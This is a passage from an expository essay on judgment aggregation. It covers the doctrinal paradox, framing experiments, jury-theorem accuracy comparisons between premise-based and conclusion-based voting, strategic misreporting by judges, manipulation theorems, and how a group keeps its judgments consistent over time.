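| Post that nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted post | 50% | 52% |

Voting on each requirement gives the employee the post, and voting on the whole profile does not. Support for separate votes was higher when the post was a reward, which suggests that people leaned towards whichever procedure was kinder to the employee. But the best predictor of their preference was how simple they found each procedure, and most found a single vote on the profile simpler. That result is hard to interpret, since people may call a procedure simple because they already like it.

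In Bonnefon (2009), *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, each participant judged the same pattern of votes twice. In the first experiment, 260 people learned that four of seven experts considered an employee competent, four considered the employee motivated, and two considered the employee both. They decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same votes again, but with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words. In the second experiment, 244 other people judged descriptions joined by "or", where three experts accepted each quality and five accepted at least one.

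| Description | Procedure that accepts it | Participants who accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and motivated | Separate votes | 61% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated | Separate votes | 45% |
| Competent or motivated | Single vote | 57% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated | Single vote | 44% |

In both experiments, most participants followed one procedure when the wording was flattering and the other when it was not, although the votes were identical. Bonnefon suggests that people worry about wrongly denying praise or wrongly attaching blame, and favour the procedure less likely to lead to that mistake. The participants always saw the flattering version first, so the order may have affected the results. They were also judging a table of other people's votes rather than deciding a case themselves. Still, the experiments give a further reason to distrust a metavote, because whoever chooses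 to ask "Is the candidate unfit?" instead of "Is the candidate fit?" may also influence how the committee counts its votes.

People may be happier with a result if their group has worked through the premises, whatever they think of the procedures in the abstract. Bonnefon cites research by Reid Hastie and colleagues, who found that juries that discussed the evidence before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied with their deliberations. He also cites an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda in which participants whose view lost were more willing to accept the group's judgment if the group had discussed the elements of the case one by one. Both findings concern discussion more than voting, so a group could get the same benefit by discussing the premises thoroughly and then voting only on the conclusion.

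In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2017), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues studied how people combine votes on arguments. They recruited 400 Americans online and gave each of them six stories about a committee of ten. In one, the committee had to decide whether the government should follow a virologist's recommendation to stock up on flu medicine. The members had voted on whether the virologist had a financial interest in the medicine. Participants chose between accepting the conclusion that followed from the majority's view and declaring the committee undecided because some members disagreed.

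Participants followed the majority in 64 per cent of responses. They did so in 68 per cent when the decision harmed nobody in particular and in 59 per cent when it harmed a particular person, such as a football player who would be banned. They were also more willing to follow a majority of nine to one than a majority of six to four. The paper reports 64 and 58 per cent for these two majorities, which does not fit the overall figure of 64 per cent. Its statistical test implies a gap of about 12 points, so the figure for the larger majority was probably about 70 per cent.

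Some participants also learned that every member would have to defend the committee's decision, or would share the blame if it proved wrong. Neither warning made a detectable difference. Most people seem not to mind if members have to answer for a decision whose grounds they voted against. But the participants never saw a vote on the conclusion itself, so they never had to choose between the majority's view of the reasons and its view of the conclusion. Few experiments pose that choice. In a review, Bonnefon (2011) observed that the doctrinal paradox had inspired intense theoretical work but that behavioural psychologists had yet to catch up.

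## Which procedure is right more often

People's preferences between the two procedures shift with the wording of the question, so a designer may do better to ask which procedure gives the right answer more often. That question makes sense only where there is a right answer, as when a court decides whether a defendant broke a valid contract, and not when three friends choose a restaurant.

### The jury theorem

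The standard tool for such comparisons is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, each judge whether a proposition is true. Each has the same competence *c*, between one half and 1, and whether one person is right does not affect the others' chances. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

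Let *M*(*x*) be the chance that a majority of the *n* members do something that each of them does, independently, with probability *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *x*ᵏ (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three judges of competence 0.7, the chance that all three are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441, so *M*(0.7) is 0.784. With eleven judges it is 0.922, and with 101 it is more than 0.9999.

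The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single member when each member is wrong more often than right. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time, and the majority in a large group is almost always wrong.

Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that some of the conditions can be relaxed. Members may differ in competence as long as their average competence is above one half. They may also follow opinion leaders to some extent, though members who copy each other too much add little to what one of them knows.

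### Two premises and a verdict

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, applied the theorem to groups that vote on premises or on a conclusion. In the contract case, assume that each judge has competence *c* on each premise, whether that premise is true or false, and that a judge's errors on the two premises are unrelated. There are four possible states of the world, because the contract may or may not have been valid and the behaviour may or may not have been a breach. The chance that the court reaches the right verdict depends on the state:

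| What is true | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both premises | *M*(*c*)² | *M*(*c*²) |
| Only one premise | 1 − *M*(*c*) × *M*(1 − *c*) | 1 − *M*(*c*(1 − *c*)) |
| Neither premise | 1 − *M*(1 − *c*)² | 1 − *M*((1 − *c*)²) |

In the first row the defendant is liable. A premise-based court gets this right if a majority accepts each premise, and a conclusion-based court gets it right if a majority of judges each accept both. In the other rows the court is wrong only if it finds the defendant liable. If one premise is false, a premise-based court makes that mistake when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. A single judge makes the same mistake with probability *c*(1 − *c*). A procedure's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in the four states, weighted by how likely each state is.

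With three judges of competence 0.7, the results are as follows.

| What is true | One judge alone | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both premises | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Only one premise | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither premise | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| Average, if all four states are equally likely | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.809 |

When both premises are true, each majority is right with probability 0.784, so the premise-based court correctly finds liability with probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single judge accepts both premises with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and at least two of three do so with probability 0.485, which is the conclusion-based court's chance of being right. When one premise is false, the premise-based court wrongly finds liability with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. A single judge does so with probability 0.21, and the conclusion-based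 court with probability 0.114. When both premises are false, the premise-based court errs with probability 0.047 and the conclusion-based court with probability 0.023. The case with one false premise counts twice in the average because it covers two of the four states.

The premise-based procedure finds defendants liable more easily, so it does better when the defendant is liable and worse when the defendant is not. Across the four states these effects almost cancel out, and the conclusion-based procedure is right more often by about one case in 750.

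This tiny lead comes from the only pattern of votes on which the two procedures disagree, the one in the contract case. If the contract was as likely to be valid as not before anyone voted, two votes for it and one against count the same as a single vote for it from a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time, so the probability that it was valid is 0.7. The same goes for the breach, so the probability that the defendant is liable is 0.49. The vote on the verdict, which lets the defendant off, is therefore right 51 times in 100.

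The same reasoning gives a rule for any bench of three, if the two premises are independent and equally likely to be true. Voting on the premises is more accurate if, after a 2–1 vote for each, the probability that both are true is above one half. Each premise then needs a probability above √0.5, or odds above 1 + √2, about 2.41 to one. A premise's odds after the vote are its odds before the vote multiplied by the odds that a judge gets it right. With competence 0.7, the judge's odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. If each premise is true half the time, the product is 2.33, just below the threshold, so the conclusion-based procedure is slightly more accurate. If each is true 70 per cent of the time, the product is 5.4, and the premise-based procedure is right with probability 0.736, against 0.698 for the conclusion-based one. If each is true 30 per cent of the time, the product is 1, and the conclusion-based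 procedure is right with probability 0.895, against 0.871 for the premise-based one.

This last comparison also shows why averages can mislead. When each premise is true 30 per cent of the time, 91 per cent of defendants are not liable, so a court that always found for the defendant without hearing evidence would be right more often than one using either procedure. List objects to averages for this reason, and compares such a court to a medical test that always comes out negative, which is useless even though it is nearly always right about a rare disease. He prefers to report separately how often a group recognises a true conclusion and how often it recognises a false one.

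### As the group grows

The near-tie between the procedures disappears in larger groups. The table keeps competence at 0.7 and the four states equally likely.

| Members | Premise-based, average | Conclusion-based, average | Premise-based, both premises true | Conclusion-based, both premises true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| 11 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.473 |
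| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.855 | over 0.999 | 0.420 |
| 1,001 | over 0.999 | 0.816 | over 0.999 | 0.263 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The premise-based procedure follows the jury theorem, because members are better than chance on each premise. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the theorem works in reverse when both premises are true. A member recognises both only 49 per cent of the time, so in a very large group about 49 per cent vote for the true conclusion and it loses. When at least one premise is false, most members vote correctly and the group is nearly always right. The group is therefore right in three of the four states, as a body that rejected every case would be. Its average accuracy rises at first because, as the group grows, it quickly stops accepting false conclusions but only slowly stops accepting true ones.

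The failure ends once *c*² is above one half, which means *c* is above about 0.707. Majority votes in large groups stop contradicting each other above the same threshold. Just above it, the improvement is slow. With competence 0.72, a group of 101 that votes on the conclusion recognises a true conclusion only about 64 per cent of the time.

A pattern of votes that barely favours the defendant on a bench of three can be strong evidence against the defendant in a large group. Suppose 55 of 101 members accept each premise, but only 30 accept both, so the conclusion loses a direct vote by 71 to 30. Each premise still has nine more supporters than opponents. If every member has competence 0.7, the odds that each premise is true are (7/3)⁹, or about 2,000 to one, so the conclusion is almost certainly true.

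More premises make both procedures worse at recognising a true conclusion. If a candidate for promotion meets all three of a committee's criteria, three members of competence 0.7 will recognise this 48 per cent of the time if they vote on each criterion, and 27 per cent of the time if they vote on the promotion. List shows that the results carry over to conclusions that are true if any one premise is true, with the roles of true and false conclusions reversed. If either of two grounds is enough for a retrial, and the judges of a large court have a competence between 0.5 and 0.707 on each, a direct vote on whether to order a retrial will grant one to nearly every appellant, including those who have neither ground.

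### Right for the right reasons

A group can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose the contract was valid and the defendant kept to it, so the court should find for the defendant. A judge who thinks the contract was void and the defendant broke its terms reaches the same verdict but is wrong on both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore calculate separately how often a group is right for the right reasons. A premise-based group meets this standard when the majority view on each premise is correct. A conclusion-based group meets it when a majority of its members are each right on every premise.

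The chances are then *M*(*c*)² for the premise-based procedure and *M*(*c*²) for the conclusion-based procedure in every state, not only when both premises are true. With three judges of competence 0.7, they are 0.615 and 0.485. The conclusion-based procedure loses all of the advantage it had when one premise was false, because that advantage came from errors that happened to support the right verdict.

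On this measure the premise-based procedure never does worse than the conclusion-based one. If most members are right about both premises, then most are right about the first and most are right about the second. The converse does not hold, because the two majorities may consist of different people. In a large group whose members have competence between 0.5 and 0.707, the premise-based procedure is almost always right for the right reasons, while the conclusion-based procedure almost never is.

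Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think this comparison is unfair. A group that votes only on the conclusion has no official reasons, so Bovens and Rabinowicz had to supply some, and they counted as an error every case in which no complete set of answers had an absolute majority. Hartmann and Sprenger instead have members vote for complete sets of answers. The set with the most votes wins, and one designated member's set prevails in a tie, so the rule always gives an answer. With three judges of competence 0.7, this raises the chance of getting every answer right from 0.485 to 0.565. It also removes the failure in large groups, because when both premises are true, 49 per cent of members hold the correct set and the wrong sets attract only 21, 21 and 9 per cent.

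The premise-based procedure also does better than this stronger rival. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that for any competence above one half, it gets all the answers right more often than any other unbiased rule. A rule is unbiased if it favours neither answer on any premise, so that if every member switched their answer on the contract, the group would switch too. The proof treats the members' votes as evidence. If all combinations of answers are equally likely before the vote, the most probable one afterwards matches the majority's answer on each premise, which is the combination the premise-based procedure selects. An unbiased rule is equally accurate whichever combination is true, so the result holds however likely the premises are.

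This theorem is compatible with the conclusion-based procedure's small lead among three judges. In the contract case, "contract and breach" has a probability of 0.49, and the three alternatives have 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. "Contract and breach" is the most probable of the four, but the alternatives add up to 0.51, so it is slightly more likely than not that the defendant is not liable. A court should therefore find liability if it wants the most probable account of what happened, but not if it cares only about getting the verdict right.

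Whether the right reasons matter as well as the right conclusion depends on what a group does with its decision. Hartmann and Sprenger describe a council that rejects a new harbour because it expects the harbour to lose money, and later learns that it would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve. The rejection was still correct, and the wrong reason may have done no harm. But a job applicant who learns that an employer rejected her on mistaken grounds can contest the decision even if she was unsuitable, and a journal referee who recommends rejection because of an error that isn't there may lose the editor's trust. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that if knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method, a small group that is right more often when it votes on the conclusion may also know more that way.

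Hartmann and Sprenger admit that voting on each premise can be awkward for a public body, which may have to split up a motion and then accept a conclusion that few members support. They report that voting on complete sets of answers is often only slightly less reliable than voting on each premise, so a council could reasonably vote on rival motions that each include their reasons.

### Specialists and linked premises

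All these figures assume that members are equally good at judging both premises. If their competences on the two premises are *c*₁ and *c*₂, a large group that votes on the conclusion recognises a true conclusion only if *c*₁ × *c*₂ is more than one half. Competences of 0.95 and 0.55 just meet this condition, while 0.9 and 0.55 just miss it. If the group votes on the premises instead, its members need only be better than chance on each.

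The difference between the two procedures is greater when members are specialists. Suppose half the members of a large board are engineers, who judge a technical premise correctly 90 per cent of the time but can only guess about a financial one, and the other half are accountants with the opposite strengths. Average competence on each premise is 0.7, so voting on the premises works well. But each member gets both premises right only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent if every member had competence 0.7 on both. If the board votes on the conclusion, the engineers' guesses about finance cancel what the accountants know.

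The truth of one premise may be linked to the truth of the other, as when a supplier who drafts careless contracts also tends to break them. This changes only how likely each combination of true and false premises is. If the two premises are always both true or both false, and each possibility is equally likely, three judges of competence 0.7 are right 78 per cent of the time when they vote on the premises and 73 per cent when they vote on the verdict. If exactly one of the two premises is true in every case, the figures are 83 and 89 per cent.

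The other kind of link is between a member's errors. A careful judge may be right about both premises and a careless one wrong about both. Majority votes never conflict when this link is perfect, and a weaker link also helps. If the correlation between a member's errors is ρ, a member of competence *c* gets both premises right with probability *c*² + ρ*c*(1 − *c*). With competence 0.7, a correlation of about 0.05 lifts this probability above one half, which is enough to prevent the collapse of the conclusion-based procedure that the table shows for large groups. With competence 0.6, it takes a correlation of about 0.58, so the collapse is much harder to prevent when members are clearly weaker.

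Discussion before the vote can affect both competence and these links. Siebe (2024), in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*, argues that which procedure is more accurate depends on how the members deliberated, and which kind of deliberation is best depends on how they will vote. In both of Siebe's models, deliberation makes each member more competent but the group less competent.

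### When the conclusion is easier to judge

In the calculations so far, members work out the conclusion from the premises. List points out that people can sometimes judge a conclusion better than its premises. He imagines the board of a space agency deciding whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Each expert may be good at sensing that something is wrong but bad at telling which component is faulty.

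Suppose one of three components is faulty. Each expert has a 30 per cent chance of blaming the right component and a 15 per cent chance of blaming each of the others, which gives a 60 per cent chance in total of concluding that there is a fault somewhere. A large board that votes on whether the shuttle is safe will almost certainly ground it. If the board votes on each component instead, about 70 per cent of the experts will clear even the faulty one, so the board will clear all three and declare the shuttle safe.

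List concludes that a group should vote on whichever propositions its members are better than chance at judging. A tenure committee can probably judge teaching and research better separately than in combination. An inspection team with a strong sense that something is wrong should be able to stop a launch without first agreeing on what the problem is.

### Unequal costs of error

The averages count every error equally, which few groups would do. With three judges of competence 0.7 and equally likely states, a court hears 250 liable and 750 non-liable defendants in every thousand cases. If it votes on the premises, it lets off 96 liable defendants and holds 96 non-liable ones liable. If it votes on the verdict, it lets off 129 liable defendants and holds 63 non-liable ones liable. The totals are almost the same, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Voting on the premises is better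 only if letting off a liable defendant is at least about 4 per cent worse than holding a non-liable one liable.

In large groups, voting on the conclusion is a poor way to be cautious, because it avoids false acceptances by rejecting nearly everything. List notes that supermajority thresholds can protect against the worse error. If 101 members each have competence 0.7 and each premise needs 60 votes, the group would almost never accept a false premise, and would still accept both premises in about 98 per cent of the cases in which both are true.

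Thresholds can also reflect how likely a premise is before anyone votes. With three members of competence 0.7, a premise that is true less than 30 per cent of the time is more likely false than true even after a 2–1 vote in its favour, so the group should require all three votes. Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem does not cover such rules because they are biased. In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) study which rules make full use of members' private information when all members want the group to judge correctly and vote accordingly. They find that the best rule sometimes, but not always, sets a quota of votes for each issue. In *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, Bozbay (2015) shows that some rule can always use all the information when there are two independent issues, but that there may be no such rule when the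 issues are connected.

De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, find that a group of rational members with a common aim, whatever its size, uses its members' information better by voting on the premises than by voting on the outcome. Such members can at least match a vote on the outcome, because those who accept the conclusion can vote yes on every premise and the others can vote no on every premise. The three judges did slightly better by voting on the verdict only because, in a vote on the premises, each of them would vote on every one exactly as they saw it.

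## How members can gain by misreporting their judgments

When votes on the premises decide the verdict, some members have a reason to vote against their own judgment on a premise. In the contract case, Judge A believes that there was a valid contract and that the defendant kept to it. If all three judges vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, the court finds the defendant liable, which A thinks is wrong. A can prevent this by voting that there was no valid contract.

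| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | No (believes yes) | No | |
| Judge B | No | Yes | |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | |
| Court | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No |

Judge A has obtained the verdict A believes is right by denying that there was a contract, although A believes there was one. As a result, the court officially holds that there was no contract, even though two of its three judges think there was. Judge B could get the same verdict by denying the breach. Judge C wants a finding of liability and can do nothing more to bring it about than vote honestly.

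Under the conclusion-based procedure, A votes only on liability. An honest "no" supports the verdict A wants, and a dishonest "yes" could only make that verdict less likely. A judge who cares only about the verdict therefore gains nothing by lying.

Under the premise-based procedure, members who oppose the conclusion can gain by voting against premises they accept if the conclusion requires every premise. If one premise is enough, members who support the conclusion can gain by voting for premises they reject. In the retrial case, the judge who accepts only the ground of inadmissible evidence can also vote that the confession was forced. That ground then passes by two votes to one, and the appellant gets a retrial.

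### Which rules leave an opening

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the wish to do so. They call a rule *manipulable* if, for some profile, a member who disagrees with the group about a proposition could make the group's judgment match their own by submitting a different judgment set, whether or not the member wants to.

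They prove that a rule with universal domain resists manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Independence means that the group's judgment on *p* depends only on the votes on *p*, so a member cannot change it by lying about other propositions. Monotonicity means that an extra vote for *p* never turns acceptance into rejection, so lying about *p* cannot bring the group's judgment on *p* closer to the member's own.

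For the converse, suppose that two profiles contain the same votes on *p* but lead to different group judgments on it. If we replace the judgment sets in the first profile with those in the second, one member at a time, the group's judgment on *p* flips at some point. The member whose set has just changed holds the same view of *p* in both sets, so they disagree with the group about *p* either before or after the change. In that situation, they could change the group's judgment by submitting the other set.

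| Rule | Resists manipulation? | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote on each proposition | Yes | Can contradict itself |
| Same supermajority for each proposition | Yes | Leaves questions open |
| Conclusion-based | Yes | No judgment on the premises |
| Premise-based | Only on the premises | Members can manipulate the conclusion |
| Nearest consistent judgment set | No | Members can manipulate any proposition |

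The impossibility theorem concerns agendas on which chains of inference link every proposition to every other. Dietrich and List require a rule to give complete and consistent results for every profile, and to be *responsive*, meaning that each proposition is accepted under some profiles and rejected under others. On these agendas, the only such rules that resist manipulation are dictatorships. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar theorem in the 1970s about elections with three or more possible winners.

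Like the earlier dictatorship theorems, this one can apply to a court whose judges also vote on the legal rule. If the law is fixed, the court can still resist manipulation by adopting a voting rule that lets any judge veto a finding of a contract, a breach or liability.

The problem also affects groups that estimate quantities. The three experts who put a country's workforce at 25, 39 and 26 million would get 30 million by averaging their figures. The first expert can bring the average down to exactly 25 million by reporting 10 million. The median stays at 26 million whether that expert reports 25 or 10. But medians of linked quantities can be inconsistent. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove that whenever three or more issues are linked in a way that cannot be reduced to clashes between pairs, no rule can resist manipulation while always giving consistent results, treating members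 equally and staying neutral between two rival sets of estimates.

### Caring about the verdict, the reasons or both

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if a member wants to use it. Dietrich and List point out that believing a proposition differs from wanting the group to accept it. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions warm the planet and still want a committee to deny it, because a finding that they do would raise the company's taxes. A rule is *strategy-proof* for members with certain preferences if none of them ever does better by misreporting. If members prefer judgment sets that agree with their own on more of the agenda, whichever propositions those are, strategy-proofness and resistance to manipulation are equivalent.

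Judge A's choice shows why preferences matter:

| A's vote on the contract | Court's judgment | Where the court agrees with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (honest) | Contract, breach, liable | On the contract |
| No (dishonest) | No contract, breach, not liable | On liability |

A lies if A cares only about the verdict, but votes honestly if A cares only about the court's findings on the premises. If A cares about both, A's vote depends on which matters more to A, since the court can agree with A on only one of the two. Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for members who care only about the premises. They think such preferences make sense when findings on the premises have consequences of their own, such as setting precedents. Economists tend to expect members to care about outcomes, and deliberative democrats hope that they will care about reasons. Dietrich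 and List regard what members care about as an empirical question.

If all members care only about the verdict, both procedures produce the same verdict, because supporters of the conclusion can vote "yes" on every premise and opponents can vote "no" on every premise. The premise-based procedure then loses the accuracy advantage it has in large groups when members vote honestly.

The group also ends up with a false record. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) imagines a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support cutting emissions if it accepts this and also accepts that the cuts would harm neither the economy nor individual liberty. Two members oppose the cuts, one to protect the economy and the other to protect liberty. To be safe, both vote "no" on all three premises, so the party denies a fact that every member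 believes. Either of them could have blocked the policy by lying about a single premise, without denying global warming. But voting "no" on everything is at least as effective, however the others vote.

A chair who expects members to care only about the verdict should therefore let them vote on it directly. The result will be the same, and the group won't commit itself to findings that most of its members think are false.

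This safeguard works only if the group decides nothing but the verdict. Moen considers a version of the conclusion-based procedure in which the group also adjusts its findings on the premises to fit the verdict. Suppose a court that finds for the defendant would drop its finding that there was a contract. If Judge A cares only about the premises, A would then do better to vote "liable", because the court would at least agree with A about the contract. Moen has both A and B lie here, but B has no reason to, since B already gets everything B wants when the court drops that finding. Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, study courts that decide a case and write the rule behind the decision together. They show that judges may then vote insincerely even on who wins, more often in extreme cases. This insincere voting makes the court look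 less divided than it is.

### Misreporting for the good of the group

Members may also misreport when they all want the group to be right. De Clippel and Eliaz point out that a member's vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and that such a split is evidence. Suppose eleven judges of competence 0.7 vote on a defendant's liability, and the four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. One judge accepts that there was a contract but denies that it was breached, and the other ten vote honestly. If those ten split five to five, five of them have accepted both premises. That is close to what one would expect if both are true, but unlikely if either is false. The probability that the defendant is liable is then about 74 per cent, so the eleventh judge should vote "liable" even though his own judgments imply the opposite.

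De Clippel and Eliaz find that when members reason this way, a direct vote on the outcome almost always becomes reliable as the group grows, and voting on the premises then adds little. Large groups thus avoid the failure that occurs when voters of middling competence vote honestly. But the reasoning is demanding, since members have to work out how often their colleagues are wrong and what they could infer from a tie.

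### Signs that members are misreporting

A chair cannot see what members believe but can look for several signs:

- A member defends a premise in discussion and then votes against it.
- A member changes a vote on a premise once the likely verdict becomes clear.
- An opponent of the conclusion denies a premise that the evidence puts beyond serious doubt.
- Every member votes the same way on all the premises, with some accepting all of them and the rest rejecting all of them.

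The last sign can be very unlikely to appear by chance. If nine members are each equally likely to hold any of the four positions on two premises, the chance that none of them accepts just one premise is 1 in 512. But honest members could also produce this pattern if the evidence is strong or if they split along the same left–right line on both premises. *A Rule of Four, Five, or Three* notes, in discussing how the US Supreme Court chooses its cases, that observers have to infer strategic behaviour because votes do not reveal motives.

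### Remedies and their costs

If members vote simultaneously, they can't adjust their answers after seeing how their colleagues voted. Evidence that this matters comes from *Passing and Strategic Voting on the US Supreme Court*, which uses Justice Lewis Powell's conference notes to show that chief justices sometimes passed when their turn came to vote, and that passing served their purposes. The senior associate justice, who may get to choose the author of the majority opinion, also passed strategically, but the other justices apparently did not. Simultaneous voting makes it riskier to lie about a single premise, because a member has to guess which one their vote could defeat, but it doesn't stop members from voting "no" on everything.

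Secret votes make it harder for members to trade votes, because neither side can check that the other has kept the bargain. But they also protect liars from embarrassment, which rules out a remedy that List and Pettit favour, a culture in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen doubts such a culture would work even with open votes. Members would have to know one another's real judgments, and a majority that got the result it wanted by lying would have little reason to disapprove.

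Having to give written reasons makes lying more work. If A has to explain, before seeing the other votes, why the contract was void, the other judges can test the explanation. But the requirement takes time, and a skilful writer can defend a view without believing it. It also disadvantages honest members who judge well but explain badly, like the experts who can sense that a shuttle is unsafe but can't name the faulty part.

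Assigning each premise to a separate panel limits how many premises any member can lie about, but it does not remove the motive, since a judge on the contract panel who thinks there was no breach can still deny the contract. Panels also reduce accuracy unless they consist of specialists. If each member is right about a premise 70 per cent of the time, a majority of nine members is right 90 per cent of the time, but a majority of a three-member panel is right only 78 per cent of the time. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) also gives an example, taken from Dietrich and List, in which each panel accepts its own premise while every member of both panels rejects the conclusion. In the contract case, this would happen if everyone on the contract panel believed that there was a contract but no breach, and everyone on the breach panel believed the reverse.

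Some American courts go further and do not tell jurors how their answers to separate questions will affect the outcome. A Minnesota rule of civil procedure bars judges and lawyers from doing so. According to *Informing the Jury of the Legal Effect of Special Verdict Answers*, this approach began in Wisconsin, where courts wanted findings of fact free of sympathy or prejudice. Many states later let judges explain the effect in cases where the two sides share the fault, and Minnesota's rule requires it in such cases. Jurors who are told nothing may still guess, and may guess wrongly. The method does not work with a bench of judges, who know the law, or with a committee that wrote its own criteria.

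*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that working out a successful lie under the premise-based procedure can take too much computation to be practical. But this result concerns complicated agendas, and Judge A can easily see which lie would work.

### Whether judges may vote strategically

Lawyers disagree about whether such voting is wrong. In *Strategic Voting on Multimember Courts*, which condenses his 1999 law review article, the legal scholar Evan Caminker (2000) calls a vote sincere if the judge would cast it when sitting alone, and strategic if it departs from that vote to get the best result the judge's colleagues will allow. He assumes that judges want to get the law right, which sets aside bribes and career motives. He also notes that US Supreme Court justices usually cast one vote on the whole case, so they have little room to control the outcome by misreporting their judgment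 on an issue. A court that adopted the premise-based procedure would give its judges that room.

Some strategic voting is widely accepted. If Supreme Court justices split three ways over what to do with a case, one group gives up its first choice so that the Court can decide. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), Powell gave up his preferred position because he thought the case needed a single opinion of the Court. The blog post *The inevitability of strategic voting at the Supreme Court* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2012) describes such behaviour as an ordinary result of needing majorities to set precedents, with nothing unethical about it.

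Voting strategically to change the content of the law is more controversial. Caminker's main example is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a case on how strictly courts should examine laws that treat men and women differently. Justice William Brennan had argued for the strictest test three years earlier but drafted an opinion adopting an intermediate one. In Caminker's simplified account, Brennan may have feared that if he held out, other justices would settle on the most lenient test, in this case or a later one. The more he preferred the intermediate test to the most lenient one, the stronger his reason to compromise.

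Caminker then considers objections to strategic voting, mostly by judges who trade votes across cases. The first is that a litigant who would have won under sincere voting may lose. He replies that a better rule also helps future litigants, and that judges already rule against parties they think should win when they follow a precedent they believe is mistaken. The second is that a court's authority rests on giving reasons. He answers that a judge can have a reasoned view of which of two errors is worse. The third is that strategic judges hide their real motives and so avoid having to defend them in public. Caminker grants this some force but notes that it also counts against unanimous opinions that conceal disagreement. He reaches no general verdict. He thinks the objections rest on different ideas of what courts are for, and that some would also apply to practices judges already accept.

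The objection about litigants hardly applies to Judge A, who lies so that the defendant will win, as A believes the law requires. The objection about candour is much stronger. Brennan endorsed a legal test he thought second best, whereas A announces that a contract was void while believing it valid, which will mislead anyone who later relies on that finding. A judge who openly accepts the majority's view of an issue and votes accordingly deceives no one, so that case raises a different question.

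Moen concludes from strategic voting that explanations of what a group does must start from its members. In his examples, the members' aims determine the group's judgments whichever procedure it uses, so an observer who treats the group as a single reasoner will misunderstand it.

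## Keeping a group's judgments consistent over time

Pettit uses the example of a political party to show how a group can contradict itself over several months. In March the party decides by majority vote not to raise taxes if it wins office. In June it decides to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to raise other spending.

| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
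| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | No | Yes | No (cut it) |
| Member B | No | No (cut it) | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

Each member has a workable budget. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. But if the party follows the majority on each issue, it promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes. It could do that only by borrowing, which Pettit leaves out of the example.

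The votes form the same pattern as in the contract case, with the two kinds of spending in place of the contract and the breach, and the tax rise in place of liability. But nobody called any question a premise, and the party never voted on all three together. The conflict is also easy to miss because any two of the three decisions are compatible. For example, the party can raise defence spending without raising taxes if it cuts other spending. Comparing the September vote with each earlier decision separately would therefore reveal no conflict.

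A group whose members agree on policies for different reasons has no agreed premises to vote on. Pettit accepts that such a group may therefore avoid choosing between voting on premises and voting on conclusions within a single decision. Over time, however, its past policies act as premises.

### Why a lasting group has to collectivise reason

Pettit argues that any group with a shared purpose will run into this problem and will be under enormous pressure to collectivise reason, that is, to keep its judgments consistent as a group. The main steps are these:

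1. People who pursue a purpose together must agree on judgments about how to act.
2. They usually have to discuss those judgments, so the group builds up a record of them.
3. In some new cases, only one answer will fit the record.
4. A majority may prefer a different answer, so the group must choose between following its members and being consistent.
5. If a group acts on conflicting judgments, its actions cannot all serve the same purpose, or appear to.
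6. A group that can't show that it serves its purpose loses its hold on members and the respect of outsiders.
7. The group must therefore try to keep its judgments consistent.

Pettit's claim that steps 3 and 4 are more or less unavoidable is too strong. If tax revenue jumps over the summer, the party can raise both kinds of spending and keep its March promise. And if members line up in the same left–right order on every question, their majority votes never conflict, however many questions they vote on. A lasting group can't rule out such conflicts, but how often they arise depends on its members and on how closely its questions are linked.

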